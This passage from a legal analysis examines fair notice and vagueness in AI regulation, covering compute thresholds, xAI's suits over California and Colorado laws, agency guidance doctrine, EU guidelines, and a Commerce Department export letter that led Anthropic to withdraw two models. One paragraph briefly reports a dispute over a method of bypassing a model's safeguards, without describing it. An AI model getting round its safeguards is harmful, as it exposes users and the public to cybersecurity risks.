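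Merging raises the opposite problem. A developer can combine two models by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no computation. Neither model in the example exceeded the threshold alone, but the merged model's abilities come from both training runs. Adding the computation from both runs fits the law's purpose of identifying powerful models. But the wording also allows counting only the computation used to produce the final model, particularly if somebody else trained the second model.

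In *Williams*, the Supreme Court explained that a law is not vague merely because a fact is hard to prove, but is vague if nobody can say what that fact is. A developer that has lost its training logs and has to estimate the total has a problem of proof, and courts would have little sympathy. The problem is vagueness if a developer has perfect logs but does not know whether to count repeated calculations, since its engineers can work out both totals but cannot tell which one the law requires.

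Even so, a vagueness challenge to any of the three thresholds would probably fail. A model trained with ten times the threshold exceeds it under every plausible counting method, so under *Hoffman Estates* its developer could not rely on the uncertainty that developers near the line face. Those developers can leave a margin, ask the regulator or use the higher count. The European Commission has also issued guidelines on how to count, though they do not bind the courts. Under the reasoning in *Cantoni*, a law is foreseeable if most cases are clear, even if a few at its edge are hard.

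Using the higher count may bring in a model that the legislature did not mean to cover. The EU AI Act reduces that risk by letting a provider notify the Commission and argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite the number. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The number is therefore less decisive than it looks, but the provider at least learns of a designation when the Commission makes it, whereas the exporter in *Pulungan* learned of one at trial.

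A developer would have the strongest vagueness claim if one reasonable method put it just under the threshold and a regulator fined it for not using another, especially if the regulator had accepted the first method from a competitor. Both limbs of the test would then apply, and the regulator could not answer either by pointing to the developer's expertise.

### *xAI v. Bonta*

No court has yet ruled on a vagueness challenge to a compute threshold. The early vagueness suits against AI laws concern ordinary words, and Elon Musk's company xAI brought two of them. The first challenges California's AB 2013, which since 1 January 2026 has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind each system they offer to Californians. The law lists twelve topics for the summary, including the data's sources, the number of data points, and whether the datasets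 contain copyrighted material or personal information.

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2025 and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would block the law against xAI while the case continued. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argued that the law defines neither "dataset" nor "data point". It could not tell whether to list every collection it had taken from a source such as Creative Commons, or just to write that it used public information from the internet. Nor could it tell whether the summary should be "100 words or 100 pages". It also objected that the twelve topics are only a minimum, and that the law refers in one place to data used to train a system and in another to data used to develop it, which is a larger category.

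Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces his reasoning on vagueness. He wrote that "high-level summary" might not be clear alone, but that a precise list of topics follows it. The list did not have to be complete, because under the appeals court's precedents a law can be clear enough without any list of factors. He also observed that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint and had not alleged that it was ambiguous by industry standards.

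That last point applies the specialist's standard to an AI company. The judge wanted to know what "dataset" meant to people who build models, and xAI's own usage was evidence of that. But even if the word is clear enough, the level of detail required is not. An engineer can use "dataset" every day and still not know whether California wants one entry for all public web data or a thousand entries for separate collections.

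The judge left other questions open because he had so little evidence. The difference between training and development data would depend on what the legislature intended and how the industry uses the terms. xAI also asked whether it had to report on systems that it licensed from others or built by modifying licensed ones, but it had not alleged that it had any. Its motion called the law vague both on its face and as applied to xAI, but the judge understood the company to be making only an as-applied challenge, which requires an actual problem, not just a possible one. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

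xAI appealed later that month. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026 but had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The company still argues that the law is vague, though its main arguments concern free speech and trade secrets. The judge has paused the case in his own court, and developers must comply in the meantime.

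Other companies' disclosures may affect the outcome. Popular AI describes OpenAI's disclosure as sorting data from across its systems into a few broad groups, such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data. xAI's disclosure also names broad groups. If California accepts summaries like these, developers will know in practice how much detail is enough, and xAI's notice argument will weaken. If the state sued one company over a summary as general as everyone else's, that company would have the evidence of arbitrary enforcement that xAI lacks.

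AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own, and a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition. Under *Hoffman Estates*, civil enforcement favours the state, while the compelled disclosure favours xAI. Bernal thought the law probably regulates commercial speech, which receives less protection than political speech, so the compelled disclosure may help xAI less than it hoped.

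### *xAI v. Weiser*

The company's second suit challenged a broader law, Colorado's AI Act of 2024 (SB 24-205). The act required developers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A violation could cost $20,000. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 April against the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, includes a separate count on vagueness.

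Some of xAI's objections are stronger than others. The act allowed companies to widen an applicant pool "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI asked how far back a developer had to look and which groups counted. Technical expertise would not answer those questions, and two officials could answer them differently. The company also asked what makes a report of discrimination "credible" enough that a developer must notify the attorney general. A single complaint might or might not be enough.

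xAI's attack on "reasonable care" is weaker. Courts have applied that standard to businesses for centuries, and a company can take advice on it, as the court in *Cantoni* expected. xAI's objection that the definition of a high-risk system covers "virtually all uses" of AI is really about breadth rather than vagueness, since a very broad law can still be clear. The company also had to show that the act threatened it, so its complaint stated that its chatbot Grok was a high-risk system under the same definition. It could hardly then argue that it did not know whether the definition covered Grok.

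The attorney general could write rules to implement the act and had the exclusive power to enforce it. In the complaint's final objection, xAI argued that this let one official decide both what the act meant and whom to punish. *Hoffman Estates* weakens this objection, because the Supreme Court treated the village's power to adopt clarifying regulations as a reason to uphold the ordinance. But the Court was considering rules that would make a standard narrower and more predictable. If an attorney general adopted no rules, or rules as open-ended as the statute, holding both powers would make arbitrary enforcement easier.

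The court did not decide any of this. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and all three parties asked for a pause because Colorado's legislators might change the act before it took effect on 30 June. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the pause on 27 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that his order barred investigations and penalties over any violation up to fourteen days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction.

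The legislators then introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, according to Law and the Workplace's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026). The Senate passed it on 7 May and the House on 9 May, and the governor signed it the following week. The new law drops the duties on algorithmic discrimination. The National Law Review concluded that this makes many of xAI's claims moot, meaning that they no longer present a live dispute for a court to decide. Gibson (2026) recorded in *xAI v. Weiser* that the case was still formally open at the beginning of June.

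The replacement concentrates on notice to consumers and human review, but some of its duties depend on whether an automated system "materially influences" a decision, which is not obviously clearer than the old act's "substantial factor". This time, the attorney general has proposed definitions before the law takes effect. Byte Back (2026) reports that draft rules released on 11 August include detailed standards for "materially influences" and "meaningful human review". The Colorado Attorney General's Office's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October. A business that finds the definitions unclear has therefore had a chance to object before anyone can penalise it, which is the kind of clarification that *Hoffman Estates* described.

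Both suits challenge words that a legislature left undefined, not a law's reliance on a document that someone else can revise. They therefore cannot settle how much notice a specialist business is owed when the text is precise but keeps changing. xAI could have raised that question about the old Colorado act's reference to a NIST framework, but its vagueness claim does not mention the framework. A company has little reason to challenge a reference that can only help it, so the first test will probably involve a law that penalises companies for missing a revision.

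## Whether agency guidance can define the duty

Guidance is the easiest of these documents to revise. An agency can usually publish it without a legislative vote or a public consultation, and can replace it a month later. It can define a company's duty only if a binding law has adopted it. A guide incorporated into a regulation has the regulation's force. Any other guidance only explains duties that already exist, and a court may reject the explanation. Companies tend to follow it anyway, because the agency that wrote it often decides whom to investigate.

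### A guide inside a regulation

Ontario's vehicle emissions regulation adopted the environment ministry's *Drive Clean Guide* "as amended from time to time". When the province prosecuted a company under the regulation in *R v. St. Lawrence Cement*, the trial court acquitted it because the ministry had not proved the guide, which the court thought required the guide's author to attend and authenticate it. A first appeal failed, but the Ontario Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 2002 (DeLeskie, 2014, *Incorporation by Reference as a Modern Regulatory Technique*). Ontario courts must take judicial notice of regulations, which means they accept the text without proof. They must do the same for the guide, because incorporated material is "considered to be part of the text of the legislation."

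The ministry could therefore change the duty by amending its own guide. But the appeal concerned proof, so the decision gives little guidance on whether the ministry should have had that power. Canada's federal Parliament has explicitly granted a similar power. The *Canada Shipping Act, 2001* (Government of Canada, 2001) allows a regulation to incorporate technical material that the responsible minister produces, such as test methods and safety standards, including later amendments.

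A ministry's guide avoids the objection to private authors, but people still have to find the current text. Ontario's Legislation Act requires the responsible minister to keep an incorporated document readily available to the public, along with any earlier version that the regulation incorporated. Under the province's Animal Health Act, an amendment to an incorporated document takes effect only after the government publishes a notice in the official gazette, but many other statutes require no announcement.

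A notice requirement can also fail if the ministry forgets to give notice, because the law then still refers to the old version while the industry follows the new one. DeLeskie, a lawyer for another Ontario ministry, thought a prosecution was unlikely to succeed if one version permitted what the other forbade.

### Fines based on an agency's interpretation

US federal agencies may interpret existing rules without notice and comment. A company can't violate an interpretation, only the statute or regulation it interprets. But when a regulation is unclear, the outcome of a case can depend on the agency's interpretation.

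That happened to General Electric, which scrapped old electrical transformers at a shop in Georgia. The transformers contained PCBs, toxic chemicals whose disposal the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates. The company flushed the transformers with a solvent, distilled the dirty solvent to reuse most of it, and burned the contaminated remainder. The EPA read its rules as requiring the company to burn the dirty solvent without distilling it first, and fined it $25,000.

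In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted the EPA's reading of its own rules as permissible but set aside the fine. It held that the agency could not punish a company unless a company acting in good faith could identify the agency's standards with "ascertainable certainty" from the regulations and the agency's other public statements. General Electric could not, because the rules were unclear and the EPA's own offices had disagreed about them. The EPA could still enforce its reading in future.

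If the EPA had clearly published its interpretation in guidance beforehand, the fine would probably have stood, because guidance counts as one of an agency's public statements.

An agency can also publish one position and then enforce another. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces a ban on indecent broadcasts, used to stress repetition when deciding whether swearing was indecent. In 2004 it announced that a single expletive could be enough. It then applied the new policy to earlier broadcasts, including two live awards shows on Fox and an episode of a police drama on ABC that briefly showed a woman's naked buttocks. ABC and its affiliated stations faced fines of about $1.24 million.

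The Supreme Court ruled 8–0 against the FCC in *FCC v. Fox* (2012) because the broadcasters had no fair notice before the programmes aired, according to SCOTUSblog. The Court held that due process entitles companies to learn an agency's requirements in time to comply, as *Supreme Court Reiterates That Federal Agencies Must Give Fair Notice* recounts. The FCC lost even though it had not fined Fox. Justice Kennedy thought a company should not have to depend on an agency's mercy, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations*. An AI regulator that adopts an unexpected reading therefore can't cure the lack of notice just by promising to be lenient.

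### When courts defer to guidance

A few days before *Fox*, the Court decided *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), a dispute between private parties. Drug companies send sales representatives to persuade doctors to prescribe their products. For decades the companies had treated these employees as outside salesmen, who have no right to overtime pay, and the Labor Department had not objected. It then filed briefs in employees' lawsuits arguing that the representatives were not salesmen because they did not sell anything to the doctors.

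Courts at that time usually deferred to an agency's reading of its own regulations. The Court refused to do so here because the employers would have faced massive liability for their conduct before the department announced its view. It called this an "unfair surprise". A five-justice majority then interpreted the law itself and found the representatives exempt.

*Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) limited this deference. James Kisor, a veteran seeking backdated disability benefits, disputed the veterans' department's reading of the word "relevant" in its own regulation. The Court held that judges may defer only if the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous after they have tried every ordinary method of interpretation. The agency's reading must also be reasonable, represent its official position, draw on its expertise, reflect its considered judgment and not cause unfair surprise.

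In a part of the opinion that only four justices joined, Justice Kagan added that an interpretive rule can never be the basis for an enforcement action. Guidance on a statute has even less weight, because in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) the Court told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. If a US agency published guidance on the word "frontier" in an AI statute, a court could consider it and still disagree.

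In the most recent of these cases, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allegedly abandoned its own guidance. The FDA must approve new e-cigarette products, and it had published guidance on what applications should contain. Companies selling flavoured liquids relied on the agency's statements that long-term studies would probably not be necessary. The FDA rejected their applications, partly because they lacked strong evidence that the flavours helped adult smokers enough to outweigh the danger to young people. A federal appeals court accused the agency of a "surprise switcheroo", meaning that it had changed its requirements without warning.

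In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), a unanimous Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Alito wrote that an agency may change its position if it shows that it knows it is doing so, gives good reasons and considers how people have relied on the old one. But the FDA's decisions on the scientific evidence were consistent with its guidance, which had never promised that any particular kind of study would be enough. The Court sent back a separate question about the FDA's failure to review marketing plans it had told companies to submit.

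*Wages* applied administrative law's ban on arbitrary decisions, not the due process rule in *Fox*, and the companies were seeking permission to sell rather than contesting a fine. Still, its practical lesson for AI is that a company relying on guidance that asks for "adequate" tests will find it hard to prove later that the agency changed its mind, because the agency commits itself to very little by using that word.

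### What guidance can cure

Under these cases, agency guidance can cure vagueness if the agency publishes a specific reading before it penalises anyone and then applies that reading consistently. For example, California's attorney general could publish a model of the "high-level summary" that AB 2013 requires. This would show developers how much detail is enough and make it harder for officials to penalise one company for a summary like everyone else's.

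Agency guidance can fix a fair notice problem only while the agency follows it, and it can't create a duty that the law lacks. If the statute required only a summary, a guide that called for a list of every web page would add a requirement. A developer that ignored the added requirement would not have violated the law, though it might have to go to court to prove it.

In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi restored a 2017 memorandum that bars the Justice Department from using guidance as a substitute for rulemaking, and revoked a more permissive policy from 2021. The ban is aimed at documents that the department itself issues. A defendant can't enforce it in court because it is an internal policy.

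A related 2018 memorandum, which the department withdrew in 2021, covered other agencies' guidance in civil cases. It told government lawyers not to treat a breach of guidance as a breach of law. But they could use guidance that only restated the law to show that a defendant who had read it knew what the law required.

### The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice

The European Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose AI models in July 2025. It acknowledged that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The duties come from the Act, and under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission may fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently.

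The guidelines fill some of the gaps in the Act's compute threshold. They include the computation used to generate synthetic training data, along with the main training run and fine-tuning. For the example model with 100 billion parameters, that raises the total from 90% of the threshold to 102%. Under the guidelines' rough test, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning the example model on 100 billion tokens uses less than 1%, so a small firm that did only this would not take on the original developer's duties.

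The Commission accepts a compute estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations may therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. This tolerance is sensible for engineers who have to estimate the total before training ends, but it leaves a wide range of estimates for which a provider can't be sure whether it is above the threshold.

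Although the guidelines do not bind companies, they restrict the Commission. In *Dansk Rørindustri v Commission* (2005), a case about fines for price-fixing, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not depart from its published guidelines in an individual case without reasons compatible with equal treatment. A provider that counted as the guidelines recommend could mount a strong defence against a fine by citing that judgment and arguing that following the regulator's published method is not negligent. A provider that used a lower count would not break the law merely by ignoring the guidelines, but if the court agreed with the Commission's reading, the provider would struggle to argue that the fine was unforeseeable.

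Guidelines also offer a way around the EU's limits on delegation. Under Article 290, either Parliament or the Council can block a change to the 10²⁵ threshold, but neither can veto a revision of the Commission's guidelines on which operations count towards it. The synthetic data rule, for example, can bring a model within the Act. A recital supports that rule, but a revision with no basis in the Act's text or recitals would be harder to defend.

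The code of practice has a firmer legal position because the Act provides for it. Independent experts drafted the code with input from companies, researchers and civil society groups, and published it in July 2025. Until a harmonised standard is available, a provider may rely on the code to show that it meets its duties. A provider that does not follow the code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

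Following the code gives a provider less protection than following a harmonised standard, which carries a presumption of conformity. Refusing to sign the code is not an infringement, but Article 101 requires the Commission to consider a provider's commitments under the code when it sets a fine, so signing may reduce the penalty. A large developer has the resources to prove compliance in its own way, as Meta has chosen to do, but for a small one the code may be the only practical route.

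### Federal guidance under California's SB 53

Under California's SB 53, guidance can bind a developer, but only with the developer's consent. The law requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The office may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to this requirement. The federal document must set reporting standards at least roughly as strict as California's and aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

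A developer that wants to use the alternative declares its intention to the office. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's reporting duty as long as it meets the federal standards. If the developer fails to meet them, it violates the California law and can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, even if the federal document containing the standards isn't binding under federal law.

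This arrangement is easier to defend than the Washington drug law in *Dougall*. A state agency has to designate the document by regulation, and the developer has to choose it, so the developer knows that it applies. The developer can also withdraw its declaration, and the office must revoke the designation if the document no longer meets the statutory conditions. The remaining difficulty is a revision that takes effect after the developer opts in but before a withdrawal or revocation. If a federal agency shortened a reporting deadline overnight, the developer would need to know whether the designation covered only the old text. The office can avoid this problem by designating a dated version.

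### Guidance on Huawei's AI chips

US export controls show how guidance can affect liability without changing the law's text. A regulation called General Prohibition 10 forbids people to use, sell, finance or service an item with knowledge that someone has violated the export rules in connection with it. On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that advanced Chinese AI chips had probably been made in violation of those rules. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) lists three of Huawei's Ascend chips as presumptively covered. BIS can update this list, and the prohibition may also apply to unlisted chips.

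BIS applies the presumption because, in its view, most such chips were designed with American software or made with equipment that depends on American technology. Their makers would therefore have needed licences, which they probably did not have. BIS advises buyers to confirm with their suppliers that the necessary authorisations exist. It promises not to pursue anyone who obtains a chip solely to analyse its technical capabilities, but other users risk fines and imprisonment.

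The guidance relies on the regulatory definition of knowledge, which includes "an awareness of a high probability" of a violation, as Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* explains. By announcing that the probability is high, BIS gave anyone who read the announcement a reason to be aware of it. Lichtenbaum's *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) describes the guidance as notice to people and companies in the United States and abroad.

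Crowell's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* concludes that the guidance amounts to a ban on using these chips. That fairly describes its practical effect but not its legal force. The government would still have to prove that a particular chip involved a violation and that the defendant knew of the violation or was aware that it was highly probable. A jury would not have to accept the bureau's presumption under the reasoning in *Wu*, where the judge had wrongly treated an agency's classification as conclusive.

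The government's wording also changed within days. In its original press release, the Commerce Department said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. The Japan Times reported that the department later replaced this with a warning about risks, and Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) dates the updated release to 16 May. The version now online, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), describes the guidance as "alerting industry to the risks" of using the chips.

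A foreign data centre operator that read the first release would have thought the chips were banned outright. After reading the second, it might have thought it could use them if it checked their origin. The difference mattered because China threatened legal action against companies that implemented the American measures, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens 'Legal' Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025). A company facing that threat needed to know whether US law required it to avoid the chips or whether avoiding them would merely reduce a risk.

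The underlying guidance kept its presumption throughout, so the softer press release would not be a complete defence. But under *General Electric*, a court would look at all the agency's public statements. A company that relied on the second release after checking its supply chain could therefore argue that BIS had withdrawn any claim of a total ban.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also confused exporters by promising not to enforce a rule. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the buyer is elsewhere. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved part of this requirement into a new worldwide licensing scheme. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the new scheme, but did not formally repeal it. After exporters asked whether the older duty still applied, *Guidance Regarding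 Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, stated that it did.

An exporter that BIS penalised for a sale during the intervening year would have a reasonable fair notice argument. It might still fail, because the bureau had disclaimed only the new rule's requirements. The same argument would be much harder to make for sales after the 2026 guidance. That guidance also lets legitimate data centre operators keep using chips they already have, at least until further notice.

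### The order that withdrew two Anthropic models

The US government has gone beyond general guidance with the AI models themselves. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, describes the result as a de facto licensing system whose framework the government had not published by October. The framework stems from an executive order of 2 June 2026 and, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), provides for a voluntary government review of up to 30 days before a powerful model's release. Conner's earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), notes that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing requirement.

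Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different instrument to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter. The export regulations allow BIS to notify a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement applies immediately, without any amendment to the regulations. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

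The letter of 12 June covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most powerful models. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to them, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it withdrew both models for everyone. In a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties without explaining why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

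The dispute was about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein reports that the administration considered it a serious cybersecurity danger and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

In a second letter on 26 June, the Commerce Department lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. The letter said that Anthropic's talks with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls nearly three weeks after the first letter, once Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards (Cody, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, 2026).

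### The legal basis for the letter

Lutnick relied on two provisions. A section of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and section 744.22(b) of the regulations covers exports that could help military intelligence in specified countries, including China and Russia. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Egan (2026) calls the use of these controls on Anthropic's models "unprecedented".

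The letter plainly didn't match the second provision, since it covered foreign nationals of every country. The larger problem is that using a model over the internet may not be an export at all. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably isn't, because a user receives an answer but never sees the model's code or weights, the numbers it learned in training. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions. But the regulations do not treat giving a foreign person in the United States a program's executable code as a "deemed export", even though that person might reconstruct the source code from it.

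The bureau's guidance also favours Anthropic. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote access to cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when it sent the letter. Under *Fox*, the government could hardly punish a company for relying on them before 12 June. The bureau avoided that problem by applying the letter only to later access, but its new reading could still be wrong despite the advance warning.

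The procedure is also in doubt. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual notice-and-comment requirements, but the section on emerging technologies has its own consultation process. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members asked whether the department had followed that process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it.

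No court answered these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the letter exceeded the government's statutory authority. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### Whether individual notice is enough

For Anthropic, the letter satisfied the basic requirement of fair notice because it named the models, stated what the company could no longer do without a licence and warned of the penalties. It would also count as actual notice under the publication statute because it was addressed directly to the company. In *Pulungan*, by contrast, the exporter learned of the government's classification at his trial.

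Other people learned much less, because the letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Customers lost the models without being able to read the order that caused this. Another developer with an equally capable model could not tell whether it would be restricted next. It did not risk punishment under the letter to Anthropic, since the licence requirement applied only to Anthropic, but it was hard to plan a product that the government might restrict on the day of release.

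Individual notice also does little to prevent arbitrary enforcement, the second concern of the vagueness doctrine. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless" and notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* also objects to the lack of published criteria. The government can answer that it had to act quickly on evidence it could not fully disclose. That may justify a brief emergency order, but it is a weaker justification for issuing the next order without public criteria.

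The delegation question also remains open. If Congress did authorise controls on remote access, "essential to national security" probably gives the department enough guidance under the lenient federal test. But the temporary drug orders in *Touby* required thirty days' public notice, depended on listed factors and expired after a fixed period. The letter to Anthropic took effect immediately, and the House members had to ask what criteria the department would use to lift it. A court could uphold the statute and still find that the department exceeded it.

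Commerce could address most of these objections by publishing a control of general application. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could use a category reserved for newly controlled items and set out the technical characteristics that cause concern. Developers could then check a model against those characteristics before releasing it. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), sent in August, several senators asked the administration for its public standards and legal authorities.

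RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says that the threshold for models in the voluntary framework is classified. A secret threshold does not violate fair notice if companies can ignore it without a penalty. The position is different if a company that declines the review is likely to receive a letter like the one Anthropic received. The company would learn from the letter which exports now needed a licence, but not what it could have done to avoid the restriction.

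## What happens to the duty when the document changes

The export letter to Anthropic took effect as soon as the company received it. A dynamic reference can change a whole industry's duties just as suddenly, because a revision applies on the day it appears. A static reference avoids such surprises but keeps old requirements in force until the lawmaker replaces them. Some laws reduce both problems by accepting a revision only after a delay or an official review.

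### Outdated editions in US federal rules

Bremer interviewed officials at twelve federal bodies and found that some struggle to keep their references current. OSHA's crane standards from the 1960s show how this affects companies. Manufacturers usually build to the newest edition of a standard, so a company may be unable to buy equipment that meets the old one. It then has to break the rule or do without the equipment, even though the newer model is probably safer.

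Agencies cope with these changes in several ways. The simplest is a technical amendment, which lets them correct details such as a publisher's address without public comment. This helps people find the old edition, but agencies can't use it to adopt a new one.

The Coast Guard, which approves marine equipment before manufacturers sell it, can accept a design that follows a newer standard if the manufacturer shows that the design is at least as effective as the old standard requires. Bremer thinks this works well because the burden of proof is on the manufacturer. It also gives good notice, since the manufacturer knows whether the design is approved before selling it.

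OSHA inspects workplaces after the event, so it can't offer the same certainty. When an employer breaks a rule only because it follows a newer edition, an inspector may record a "de minimis" violation, one with no direct or immediate effect on safety or health. The employer still has a violation on its record, even if it followed the newer edition because nobody sells equipment that meets the old one. Other agencies decline to enforce the rule. That spares the employer the stigma, but the old text remains law and a later official could decide to enforce it.

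An agency that wants to change the text quickly can issue a direct final rule. It publishes the new rule with a start date, and the rule takes effect unless someone files a serious objection. The Federal Aviation Administration generally allows sixty days for objections. The federal pipeline safety agency's regulations list adopting new editions of technical standards as a suitable use of direct final rules, and the Coast Guard used one in 2011 to update its standards for inflatable life jackets.

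A single objection can block a direct final rule, and agencies such as OSHA that must follow extra procedures may not be able to use one at all. The method therefore suits revisions that nobody opposes. If Standard X's 2027 edition only corrected a formula, an agency could adopt it in a few months. But developers would almost certainly object to its new requirement for an outside laboratory, so the agency would have to use ordinary rulemaking.

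Static references are likely to become outdated faster in AI than in crane safety. A test that separates safe models from dangerous ones today may be too easy for every model a year later, and a law that names it would still require developers to run it, for no benefit.

### A missing day in German law

A law and the document it refers to can also change on different days. This happened in Germany in 2016, when parliament replaced its own definitions of insider dealing and market manipulation with references to the EU's Market Abuse Regulation. The new German provisions took effect on 2 July. The EU had published its regulation two years earlier, but the articles banning insider dealing and manipulation applied only from 3 July, so for one day German law punished breaches of articles that did not yet apply.

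The one day mattered mainly because Germany's criminal code requires courts to apply the mildest version of the law if it changes between an offence and the final judgment. On 7 July, under a headline about a possible general amnesty, a lawyer argued in a financial newspaper that insider dealing had been legal on 2 July, so everyone whose case was still open had to go free, however long ago they had acted.

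The argument soon reached the Federal Court of Justice. In April 2016 a Hamburg court had fined a man €650,000 for recklessly manipulating the market in March 2007. It had also ordered a company to give up €390,000 because its managing director had traded on inside information. Both appeals were pending when the law changed.

In *BGH 5 StR 532/16* (2017), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) found no gap. It reasoned that a reference merely saves parliament from reprinting a text. By naming the EU articles, parliament had made their wording part of German law from 2 July, whether or not the EU applied them yet. The court said that parliament clearly wanted to punish market abuse without interruption, and that it did not matter whether parliament had chosen the early date by mistake.

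The court treated the reference as static because the statute cited the EU regulation in full without adding "as amended". It considered static references constitutional because the legislature knows what the text says and can decide whether to adopt it.

The company then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht), which declined to take the case and approved the lower court's reading in *BVerfG 2 BvR 463/17* (2018). It said people only had to be able to find the EU text through an earlier official publication, which they could. It added that a text incorporated into a penal law need not already apply, or still apply, in its own right. A month later it reached the same result for reckless market manipulation in *BVerfG 2 BvR 375/17, 2 BvR 1785/17* (2018). Another panel of the Federal Court of Justice agreed in a ruling published by HRRS, an online criminal law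 journal.

*Keine Ahndungslücke bei Insiderhandel und Marktmanipulation*, a German commentary critical of the 2017 ruling, argues that a national parliament has no power to make an EU regulation apply early. Parliament could have passed its own ban with the same wording to cover the missing day, but it had not. The government conceded in a later bill that its original explanation had not made the intention clear enough.

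The result did not deprive the defendants of fair notice, because nobody who manipulated the market in 2007 could have been relying on a missing day in 2016. But the legality principle also forbids courts to stretch a penal statute beyond its wording, and the critics have a reasonable case on that point. A single start date for both texts would have avoided the dispute.

Under the courts' reasoning, if a law incorporates the 2025 edition of Standard X and the publisher later withdraws it, the duty still applies because the wording is already part of the law. A dynamic reference to "the edition in force" would have nothing to refer to if the publisher withdrew the standard without replacing it.

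### Retroactive punishment and the milder law

Under the legality principle, a new edition of Standard X can't criminalize a release that preceded it. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights also forbids a heavier penalty than the law allowed at the time of the act. The US Constitution's ban on *ex post facto* laws gives similar protection against criminal punishment.

This protection does little for a developer in the middle of a project. Suppose the 2027 edition binds from its publication on 1 March. A developer that releases its model on 28 February is safe, but one that releases an identical model on 2 March breaks the law, although both finished testing in January. The second developer can't call this retroactive, since the new edition applied when it released the model, but it can complain that it had no time to comply.

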